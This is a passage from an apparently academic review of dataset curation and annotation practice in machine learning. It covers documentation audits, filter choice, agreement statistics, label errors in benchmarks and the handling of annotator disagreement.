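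In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), the same researchers applied the revised rubric of 18 elements to another 30 datasets, chosen at random from 2021 to 2023. Two reviewers assessed each dataset. The best met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. The documentation for all 30 explained the dataset's purpose, and 93% met the standard for describing how the creators had collected, processed and annotated the data. None met the standard for environmental footprint, because no team had quantified it. None met the standard for "context awareness" either, which required creators to state how their own position and views might have shaped the dataset.

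These two zeros reflect the rubric as much as the datasets, since such statements are not customary in machine learning. Without those two elements, the best dataset would have passed almost everything. The median pass rate fell from 78% in 2021 to 61% in 2023, but with about ten datasets a year that could be chance, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of improvement. They also point out that good documentation is not the same as good curation, since a team can meet the rubric's criteria without much reflection, or choose its data thoughtfully and write little down.

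More documentation would at least help with the most important curation choices. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that it is often unclear where a dataset's contents came from, because its creators described their filtering and curation ambiguously. Datasheets, standard forms for describing a dataset, include questions about some of these details.

Maintaining datasets gets less attention than describing them. Archivists reappraise their holdings on a schedule, whereas ImageNet's categories for people stayed in place for about a decade. When a team corrects a dataset, few hosting sites track the versions, so two researchers may use different data under the same name. Links to datasets also stop working. Bhardwaj and colleagues want every dataset to have a permanent identifier and a description that remains even if the data disappears.

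### When human ratings pick the wrong filter

Li and colleagues tested whether people are good at recognising useful documents. They asked 16 graduate students and professors of AI to rate 499 random web documents as good or bad for training a language model. The instructions pointed them to the tests the model would face and included examples, such as a page of dial-in details for a church prayer line (bad) and a recipe for five-spice noodles (good). Three people rated each document. The average agreement between them was 71%, and all three agreed on 281 of the 499 documents.

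The team then measured how well various filters matched the majority ratings by checking how often each one scored a document that people had called good above one they had called bad. Guessing would achieve 50%. Among the simple word-based classifiers, those that produced the best and worst models were both right about 73% of the time. The filter closest to human opinion, at about 82%, worked by asking a language model whether each document would be helpful. But a model trained on the documents that filter selected scored only about 28.5 on the 22 tasks, while several of the word-based filters led to scores above 31.

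Noisy ratings do not fully explain the result, because the pattern was much the same when the researchers used only the 281 unanimous documents. They suspect that people choose documents that are too alike, but they did not test this. The models were small, and 16 AI researchers are a narrow group. Still, the result is strong evidence against one version of the first premise, that an educated reader can tell from a page whether it will improve a language model. Archive-style appraisal of single documents would probably not have produced a better model here, even if there had been money for it.

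Li and colleagues found their best reference texts by trial and error, testing several sets on a larger model. Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, and a mixture like GPT-3's to 37.5. The best set, at 41.0, combined examples of instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team had to think of trying these texts, and Reddit users had voted the posts up, but the team chose between the candidates by their test scores.

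People had also chosen the tests, which mostly covered reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense in English. The team says this focus made its models weaker at mathematics and programming, and it leaves fairness, safety and other languages largely to later work. A different filter might have won with different tests, and the experiment cannot show which tests a developer should use, because they were fixed from the start. It also would not reveal the kind of exclusion that Gururangan and colleagues found, because a filter could drop the writing of rural teenagers without changing the scores.

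Curation is therefore still human work, but in a narrower sense. People's judgement matters less for individual documents than for the goal, the candidates and the tests. It matters who makes these decisions because their effects are wide, as the reuse of FineWeb-Edu's criteria shows. This holds even though a sceptic could fairly object that a few decisions by a few engineers make curation only weakly human-centred.

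Filtering may become unnecessary as models and training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering. Larger models, if trained long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped, apparently because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Extrapolating from these experiments, the researchers estimate that training on the full 200 billion documents without filtering would begin to give better results at about 10^30 computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Below that level, they expect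 filtering to remain important.

If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers could one day stop filtering web pages for quality, which would let the students' articles back in along with the spam. Developers would still be choosing to train on the web, which overrepresents some people's writing and underrepresents others'. They would also need to watch for falsehoods, because Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often enough in its training data.

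## Labels as measurements

Once the manager of the abuse project has chosen her comments, each one needs a label, and under the second premise every label is an interpretation. Social scientists have long faced this difficulty, because they measure things like democracy and depression that nobody can observe directly. Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is also a form of measurement, and that annotation teams should borrow the social sciences' methods for checking measurements.

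### From a concept to a label

Measurement theory divides the work into four steps. In the abuse project they might go like this:

1. Define the concept. People use "abusive" for insults, threats, slurs and months of polite pestering. The team settles on one meaning, a comment that attacks or demeans a person or group, which leaves out the pestering.
2. Build the instrument. A thermometer is an instrument for temperature. Here the instrument consists of the guidelines, the question on the screen, the possible answers and however much of the thread the annotators can see.
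3. Apply it. Annotators read the comments and choose labels.
4. Question the result. The manager asks whether the same procedure would produce the same labels again, which is *reliability*, and whether the labels capture abuse as the team defined it, which is *validity*.

If an annotator labels the comment "Nice work, genius" as "not abusive", they may have misread it, the annotation tool may have hidden the post that the comment replied to, or the team's definition of abuse may leave out sarcasm. The label is the same in each case, so nobody can find the cause from the dataset alone.

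Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that people in machine learning appear to jump from a loose idea of what they want to measure straight to an instrument, without first defining it explicitly. They also argue that an explicit definition lets people outside the team dispute it. Members of the discussion site, for example, could object that the definition leaves out polite pestering, even if they knew nothing about machine learning.

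Small changes to a labelling task can change what the labels measure. The researcher who raised agreement on trial transcripts by labelling whole exchanges told Harvey and colleagues that linguists would object, because a listener who hears five times that a woman wanted sex is more affected than one who hears it once. If the aim is to measure how strongly a trial stereotypes women, her labels became more reliable but less valid. Another interviewee had crowdworkers judge the clarity of websites' terms of service. Stripping out the page code made the text easier to read but also removed the bold type and font sizes, which may help make the terms clear.

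### What agreement measures

Most teams question their results by checking whether annotators agree. The plain percentage can mislead, since two annotators who mark everything "not abusive" without reading will agree every time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, allows for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

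Here are two invented pairs of annotators, each labelling 100 comments:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "abusive" | 40 | 0 |
| Both say "not abusive" | 40 | 90 |
| Only A says "abusive" | 10 | 5 |
| Only B says "abusive" | 10 | 5 |
| P_o | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| P_e | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| κ | 0.60 | −0.05 |

In the first pair, each annotator calls half the comments abusive. By chance they would both say "abusive" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comments and both say "not abusive" on another 25%, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In the second pair, each annotator calls 5% of the comments abusive, so P_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05.

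The second pair agrees more often but has a far lower kappa. These two annotators never agreed that a comment was abusive, and the purpose of the project is to find abuse. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that some researchers with very uneven labels also report AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. For the second pair, AC1 is about 0.89. Agreement on the same 100 comments is therefore worse than chance by one measure and excellent by the other, and a reader would learn more from the four counts than from either measure.

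Researchers have not settled on a threshold for good agreement. On a widely used scale from 1977, values between 0.61 and 0.80 count as "substantial", but its creators gave no evidence for the cut-offs. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed pursued high agreement partly because reviewers expect it, even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether online texts stigmatised mental illness, and all three gave the same answer on 62% of items. In the next round, with a new annotator, the figure fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer was clearly using a different standard, but not necessarily a worse one,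 since the returning annotators had had more time for their judgments to become similar.

### Agreeing and being wrong

If the guidelines define an abusive comment as one that contains any of twelve listed swear words, two careful annotators will agree on every comment, and their kappa will be 1. The labels are perfectly reliable, but they measure swearing rather than abuse. Both annotators will pass "Nice work, genius" and flag "damn good point".

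Annotators can also share a mistake that the guidelines did not cause. ImageNet has a category for the black-footed ferret, an endangered animal people seldom see. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), wildlife experts checked the 50 test images in this category and accepted only 2. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) later accepted only 1 and found that 80% of the images showed domestic ferrets. Most likely, an image search returned pictures of pets, and annotators who didn't know the difference approved them. Asking more annotators of the same kind would only have confirmed the mistake. Across all of ImageNet's wildlife test images, the experts in the 2022 study found that 12.3% had wrong labels.

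### Five sources of trouble

To find out where annotation goes wrong, Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications from 1972 to 2026. In late 2025 they also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, mostly in law and education. All ten were based in North America, and the sample was not meant to be representative, so the interviews show how teams make decisions but not how common each practice is.

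Teams treat many of the decisions as defaults and never write them down. These include whether annotators choose from a list or answer freely, whether they can record how sure they are, whether they talk to one another or work alone, and whether the gold labels cover the whole concept. Two interviewees stressed this last point, because teams cannot use gold labels made only for easy comments to identify annotators who get the difficult ones wrong. Several interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still had to produce a single answer during adjudication, because the next stage of the project required one.

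Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources. The examples below are invented, and the remedies are theirs.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator skims for violent words and flags "I'd kill for that recipe" | Give feedback, retrain or remove the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | The guidelines never mention people who quote an insult to complain about it | Improve the instructions or the categories |
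| Impossibility | The data does not settle the case | "You know what you did" appears without its thread | Process the data again or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values or beliefs | One annotator finds a joke about priests demeaning and another does not | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator did the work | The site wants its members' opinions, but someone pastes in a language model's answers | Screen or remove annotators |

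Each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. Retraining, for example, will not help an annotator who cannot see the thread. Some managers treat all low agreement as carelessness and reject the work without paying for it, which leaves any faulty instructions in place.

Identity differs from the other sources in that the label itself may be unobjectionable. A language model might pick the same answer a member of the site would have picked, but the label still fails as a record of what members think, just as a forged ballot does not count even if the voter would have made the same choice. If the task is to name a plant's species, however, it does not matter who supplies the correct name.

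Clearer instructions may not be the right remedy for subjectivity. They can bring annotators into line with the requester's view, but the requester's judgment of the joke may be no better than theirs.

### Asking the same person twice

A manager can see that annotators disagree without knowing which of the five sources is the cause. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which would separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. To separate ambiguity from subjectivity, they suggest measuring *test-retest reliability*, which is how often the same annotator gives the same item the same label later. Someone with a settled opinion about the joke should repeat it two weeks later, while someone who was unsure what the instructions meant may not.

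Teams rarely measure this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it, a very small number even allowing for the many papers that involve no annotation. When Harvey and colleagues raised the idea with one interviewee, the reply was "I don't know that that's ever been done."

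Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then repeat the work after two weeks. Two tasks involved social judgements, such as whether a text was offensive, and two were about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On average, people gave the same answer as before 74% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers cannot explain the result. Different people agreed with one another 67% of the time, only slightly less often than people agreed with their own earlier answers.

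The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably give steadier results. People can be quite consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language-model answers on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

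However, the method failed a test of whether it could diagnose disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two language researchers to sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The two hardly agreed on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and the final categories had no significant relation to how consistent the crowdworkers had been. The study was small, and the sorting may have been at fault rather than the theory. For now, a manager can repeat items to measure how stable her labels are, but not to learn why they are unstable.

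### Kinds of validity

No single number can show that labels are valid, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence. The simplest is *face validity*, which means that a sample of labels looks right to someone who reads it. Nearly everyone Harvey and colleagues interviewed checked this informally and did not publish the results, so later users of the data have to repeat the check or do without it.

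*Content validity* means that the definition and the instrument cover the whole concept, which the list of twelve swear words fails to do. One interviewee asked people who knew the relevant theories to rate each proposed label for clarity and for fit with those theories. *Convergent validity* means that the labels correlate with other good measures of something related. Abuse labels, for example, should correlate somewhat with user reports. This is hard to check across datasets when their makers have not said what they were measuring. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2020 review of text collections annotated for negation, which found that a third came with no guidelines.

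Labels have *predictive validity* if they help to predict what they should predict. Machine-learning teams test this almost automatically when they train a model, and some interviewees considered labels valid if the model was accurate. But a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. In a project that Harvey and colleagues describe, annotators marked people's emotions at particular moments in videos, but the developers judged the labels by whether a model could tell that someone was generally sad.

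Finally, *discriminant validity* means that labels do not vary with something that should be irrelevant to them. Abuse labels would lack it if they varied with the writer's dialect. Researchers showed in 2019 that a model could identify which annotator had written an example in some widely used tests of language understanding. A model's high score on such a test may partly come from having learned the annotators' habits.

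### Errors in standard test sets

If labels are measurements, they have error rates, and researchers have tried to estimate these rates for the test sets used to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of these sets, covering images, text and audio. A program first flagged items whose labels were implausible given a trained model's predictions. Groups of five crowdworkers then compared flagged items with the original label and the model's suggested label. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

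The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items that the program had not flagged.

The 2,916 "errors" in ImageNet's test images covered several different problems. A majority of workers preferred the model's label in 1,428 cases, thought both labels fitted in 597, and thought neither did in 293. There was no majority in the other 598. Replacing the original label with the model's would therefore not have solved the problem for about half the images. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that even the unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong.

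Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the ImageNet models tested, but the larger models reproduced the labelling mistakes more closely than the smaller ones. In a simulation, a 6% increase in the prevalence of mislabelled images was enough for a small model to outperform a larger one on the corrected labels. A team with messier data than ImageNet's could therefore choose the wrong model without noticing.

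Newer audits have found more errors in ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators label all 50,000 test images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed things from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The team had already studied the dataset's faults, so it expected to write reliable guidelines in advance. But it kept having to revise them as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face.

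Counting the errors also involves interpretation. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with one from 2020. The original labels are wrong in 11.1% of cases by the newer relabelling (Guo leaves out images the annotators were unsure about) and in 15.7% by the older one. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The 2020 raters accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, while the 2026 annotators drew boxes around the objects they noticed.

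Guo also shows how errors accumulate in difficult tests. Developers often build these by keeping the items that current models get wrong, but a correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong. Of the ImageNet images that 66 models all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models recognised, which is the kind of image these developers want. In *ImageNet-Hard*, a published test built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

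Tests for language models have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a language model centred on Arabic, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, contain errors. It also notes that the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, revised 28 of its 89 tasks after release. The Jais team audited 15 Arabic test sets and removed 5.3% of their 69,168 items. The share removed was 0.6% in the cleanest set and 18.2% in a medical one.

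### When nobody defined the categories

The most thorough of these audits, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), is also the best evidence for the premise. RVL-CDIP is the standard test for sorting scanned documents by type, and its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking the label of every page and found that about 10.5% were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

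Larson and Leach had to write definitions for the dataset's 16 categories because its creators had never published any. Scanned cheques, for instance, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". They made up 8.8% of the budget pages in a first sample and 3.8% of the invoices, so the new rules assign cheques to "budget" and count a cheque labelled "invoice" as an error. Under the opposite rule, the cheques labelled "budget" would have been the errors. About half of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" fitted none of the 16 categories. Most of those that received a new label became memos, although the new criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear. The 31.3% therefore depends on how the auditors defined the categories as well as on how carefully someone originally labelled the pages.

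Models can learn such conventions without learning to recognise documents. Larson and Leach found that 3.8% of pages clearly belonged in a different category from the one they were labelled with. If the test pages are typical, a model that always chose the correct category could score at most about 96%, because its answers would not match the wrong labels. The best published score is 98.8%, so that model must have reproduced some of the mistakes. One recurring page contains only a notice that an image is not available online, and most copies are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels labelled every copy in the test set an advertisement.

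Automatic error detection, including the method that Northcutt and colleagues used, has the same weakness. It compares labels with the predictions of a model, often one trained on the same kind of labels. Random slips conflict with those predictions, but a model that has learned a consistent mistake predicts it too, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

### Labels that are close to plain facts

A sceptic could reply that this applies only to badly defined categories, and that many labels are plain facts. If a photograph shows a horse, an annotator who labels it "ship" has made a mistake rather than offered a different interpretation.

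For some tasks that is nearly right. Northcutt and colleagues found only 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 digits. CIFAR-10 sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as ship and horse. Guo compared its labels with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the label for 0.8% of images. These tasks have a few categories that are easy to tell apart and that almost everyone learned as a child, so a requester can rely on definitions the annotators already share.

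Even when each car in a street scene is easy to identify, the number of cars depends on what the annotators are told to count. The annotators for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found 60% more objects than the original labels in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and 40% more in COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Earlier annotators had missed some of these objects, but others were in regions or groups that the original datasets had deliberately ignored, so part of the increase comes from a change of rule. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object in an image and found that the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked. They switched to asking for the objects that people notice at first sight, a rule that is easier to apply but is also a judgement.

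The premise is therefore true of all labels in a weak sense, because somebody has to choose the categories and the rule for applying them. It is true in a stronger sense when a different reasonable reading would have produced a different label. That applies to many abuse labels and hardly any digit labels, with labels for letters and memos in between. The stronger sense matters more to a requester, because it determines how much work the definition needs and how much a change of annotators could alter the result.

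The weak version applies even to computer code, because someone has to write the tests that a program passes or fails. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) recounts how researchers added many new tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and found that the original tests had accepted wrong solutions. Automated results can also agree and still be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited tests in which an AI system has to apply written rules to a case. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and re-running the calculation did not reveal this because it repeated the same error.

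## When annotators disagree

The third premise is that two competent people sometimes label the same item differently without either making a mistake. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) goes further and calls the idea of a single correct answer a fallacy. Its evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people read sentences from medical texts and marked how two highlighted terms were related.

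Annotators disagreed about a sentence that reported signs of a rare disease in connection with gadolinium agents, which doctors inject before some scans. Some marked the disease as a side effect of the agents, and others marked the agents as its cause. The task defined the two relations separately, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied. Everyone agreed that "treats" was the right relation in a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split over a sentence about the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is information about the sentence, and that a developer could give the clear example more weight in training than the vague one.

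They also doubt that longer guidelines help. One set from 2002 told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as locating her there. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree, but on a reading that few of them would have chosen.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Their examples show only that some sentences are vague and some categories overlap, which is enough to support the third premise but not this claim. If consensus made labels true, the ImageNet annotators who labeled domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets would have been right.

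### Apply our rule, or tell us your view

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the requester asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which annotators apply the requester's rule, from *descriptive* annotation, in which they give their own view. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Disagreement in a prescriptive project means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, but in a descriptive project it may be the main finding.

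Röttger and colleagues argue that the teams behind most datasets for language tasks gave annotators too little guidance to apply one standard, but didn't set out to survey their opinions either. To show the difference between these two approaches, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
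|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply these criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply these criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators were randomly assigned their instructions, so carelessness or lack of skill can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. People who would have disagreed when giving their own views could apply someone else's rule consistently. The short definition had no measurable effect, and the annotators who received it disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion. A requester who supplies only a short definition may therefore be collecting opinions without realising it.

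High agreement doesn't show that the rule was good. Somebody still has to decide which view of hatefulness to write into the guidelines, and may ignore the people most affected. Outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it. In a descriptive project, the requester instead has to say whose views the annotators represent and then recruit enough of those people, which can mean dozens or hundreds for each item.

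### What a majority vote removes

Suppose the manager of the abuse project asks for personal views. In her pool of annotators, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. A certain comment strikes 30% of group A as abusive, but 80% of group B. The share of the whole pool that finds it abusive is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40

In a vote among a large sample, 60% say "not abusive", and that becomes the label. Four-fifths of group B called the comment abusive, but the data no longer shows it. If the comment was an insult aimed at group B, they are also the people the model was supposed to protect. Such splits are realistic. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites evidence that people flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial group.

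The vote also overrules many members of group A. Of every 100 annotators, 24 members of A and 16 members of B found the comment abusive. But most of A agrees with the outcome, while most of B disagrees.

With only three annotators per comment, the label depends heavily on who happens to be assigned. The chance that none of them belongs to group B is 51%, and the chance that at least two say "abusive" is 35%. With 101 annotators, the chance of an "abusive" majority falls to about 2%. Hiring more people from the same pool makes the label more reliable, but also makes it more certain that the other annotators will outvote group B.

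Majority voting can also make a model look better than its users would find it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on a model that detects toxic comments. Tested against majority labels, the model scored 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the test properly accounted for annotators who disagreed with the majority, the score fell to 0.73. No model could have matched every annotator, because they labelled the same comments differently.

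### Beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts to find out why people differ about offensive language. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, including a question about why there is no white history month. Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted nobody. Participants then answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes, including their views on free speech and how far they endorsed racist beliefs.

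Beliefs mattered most for the prejudiced posts. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts (a correlation of −0.51). People who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.45). Black participants rated them only slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Traditionalism best predicted how offensive people found the swearing (0.25).

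Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Participants who endorsed racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09. A second study used 571 posts and 173 annotators, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary annotation project. In that study, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

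Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through PerspectiveAPI, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who held stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of other annotators (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot, so it is only tentative evidence that a product's scores can reflect some annotators' views more than others'.

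Carelessness would not produce a correlation of −0.51 with a person's beliefs, so the experiment is good evidence that people disagree for reasons other than carelessness. It doesn't show that all the ratings are equally sound. An annotator who sees nothing offensive in a racist post has answered honestly, but many people would say the answer is wrong. "Neither has made a mistake" can mean that both annotators did the task properly or that both judgements are acceptable. The experiment supports only the first claim, and whether both judgements are acceptable is a moral question that can't be settled by counting ratings.

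### A hundred opinions on one chatbot

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show whether the public is divided or the sample of raters is unusual. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups. Each person judged the same 350 short conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The team discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

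Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Some of the rated remarks were very mild. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a conversation from a larger companion set in which the user says that they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. One rater might find that reply considerate, and another might find it cold towards someone who could be in distress.

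An in-house safety expert had also labelled the 350 conversations, and five other experts had checked the labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of conversations, with 30% unsafe according to the expert but safe according to the crowd, and 4% the reverse. The voting rule may partly explain why the crowd labelled fewer conversations unsafe, because a conversation that worries 40% of raters counts as safe. The experts also write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have been applying its policy while the crowd was closer to giving its own views.

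The dataset is less informative about particular groups. After the exclusions, each ethnic group had between 13 and 25 members, so a few unusual people could shift the group's results. Which group agreed most among themselves also depends on the measure used. Latino raters agreed most by a chance-corrected measure, and white raters by two simpler ones. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others for judgements of safety, and that a diverse pool disagrees much more.

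More recent work shows how far a requester can reduce disagreement. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), 1,934 annotators rated chatbot answers in 47 language varieties by how close they came to what a native speaker would write. The 81,014 annotations had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. This measure of agreement is related to kappa but works for rating scales and more than two annotators. Agreement was highest, at 0.86, for tone, which might seem the most personal of the four qualities they rated. The team then combined the ratings by majority vote.

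This is strong evidence that prescriptive annotation can work at scale, even for a quality as elusive as tone, but weak evidence against the third premise, because the procedure was designed to produce agreement. The team broke each quality down into a detailed rubric, recruited annotators from the region where people speak the variety, used tests to screen out unreliable annotators, and had experts give feedback to the rest. Whitehouse and colleagues did not compare social groups within a language, so their figures cannot show whether a different pool would have preferred a different tone.

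### How much do groups explain?

The figures from Sap and colleagues support the view that people differ but that demographic groups have little to do with it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that another accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive participants found the prejudiced posts, and political leaning for about 14%. The gap between Black and white participants accounts for roughly 1%. Most Black and white participants gave similar ratings, and two people of the same race could easily differ by more than the two group averages did.

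A developer who recruits a few people from each group and treats them as spokespeople for that group is therefore making a mistake. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators also investigate and report annotators' attitudes, for instance by asking one question about each. The answers would be more informative than race alone, although annotators might reasonably object to an employer keeping records of their political beliefs.

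But even when group membership explains little of the variation in individual answers, the mix of groups in the pool can still decide the majority label. In the invented example, groups A and B are 50 points apart, yet group membership accounts for only a sixth of the variation. If the pool were half A and half B, 55% would find the comment abusive instead of 40%, and the majority label would change even though no individual had changed their answer. The sceptic's figures are a reason not to stereotype annotators, but they don't show that the make-up of the pool is unimportant.

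### Belief or noise

Some disagreement is noise, because people misread, get bored or press the wrong key. If noise were the only cause, annotators would agree with one another about as often as they agree with their own earlier answers. In a small retest on contested texts, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators agreed with one another 67% of the time and with their own earlier answers 74% of the time. These rates are close, so much of the apparent conflict over those texts was inconsistency within each person. The remaining gap suggests that people also differed from one another, but by less than the raw disagreement implies.

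Keeping every label is therefore not enough, and even critics of majority voting discard some annotators. Aroyo and Welty write each annotator's answer as a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each possible relation, and add up the rows for a sentence. They measure how closely each annotator's row matches the total for everybody else. They classify annotators as low-quality workers if they consistently differ from the crowd and don't usually agree with any other individual. They set aside the least clear sentences first, so that nobody looks unreliable just because they were given unclear ones.

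This protects dissenting annotators only if others share their view. An annotator with an unusual but considered view looks the same as one who clicks at random, especially if few others in the pool come from the same background. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the chatbot conversations. They excluded raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Most of these raters were probably not paying attention, but someone could sincerely believe that nothing in the conversations was unsafe. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from error and poor task design.

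Noise can also hide disagreement. Munir and colleagues describe data workers who give the answer they think the requester wants, to avoid losing pay. Their labels would show high agreement even where their opinions differ. Munir and colleagues chose their 346 papers partly by searching for terms such as "disagreement" and "epistemic justice", so their review is a better guide to the criticisms than to how common this behaviour is.

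### Three ways to keep the disagreement

*Perspectivism* refers to methods that preserve annotators' separate answers. Frenda notes in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* that people often disagree systematically even on seemingly objective tasks, so these methods apply to more than matters of opinion.

The simplest method is to train on the distribution of labels. Instead of recording the invented comment as "not abusive", or 0, the manager records it as 0.4. For a model that outputs the probability p, a common formula for the error is

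error = −[0.4 × log(p) + 0.6 × log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p is exactly 0.4, so training pushes the model to predict how divided people will be. The quality of the target depends on the sample of annotators. With three annotators, the target can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the distribution stabilized at about 15 annotators per sentence.

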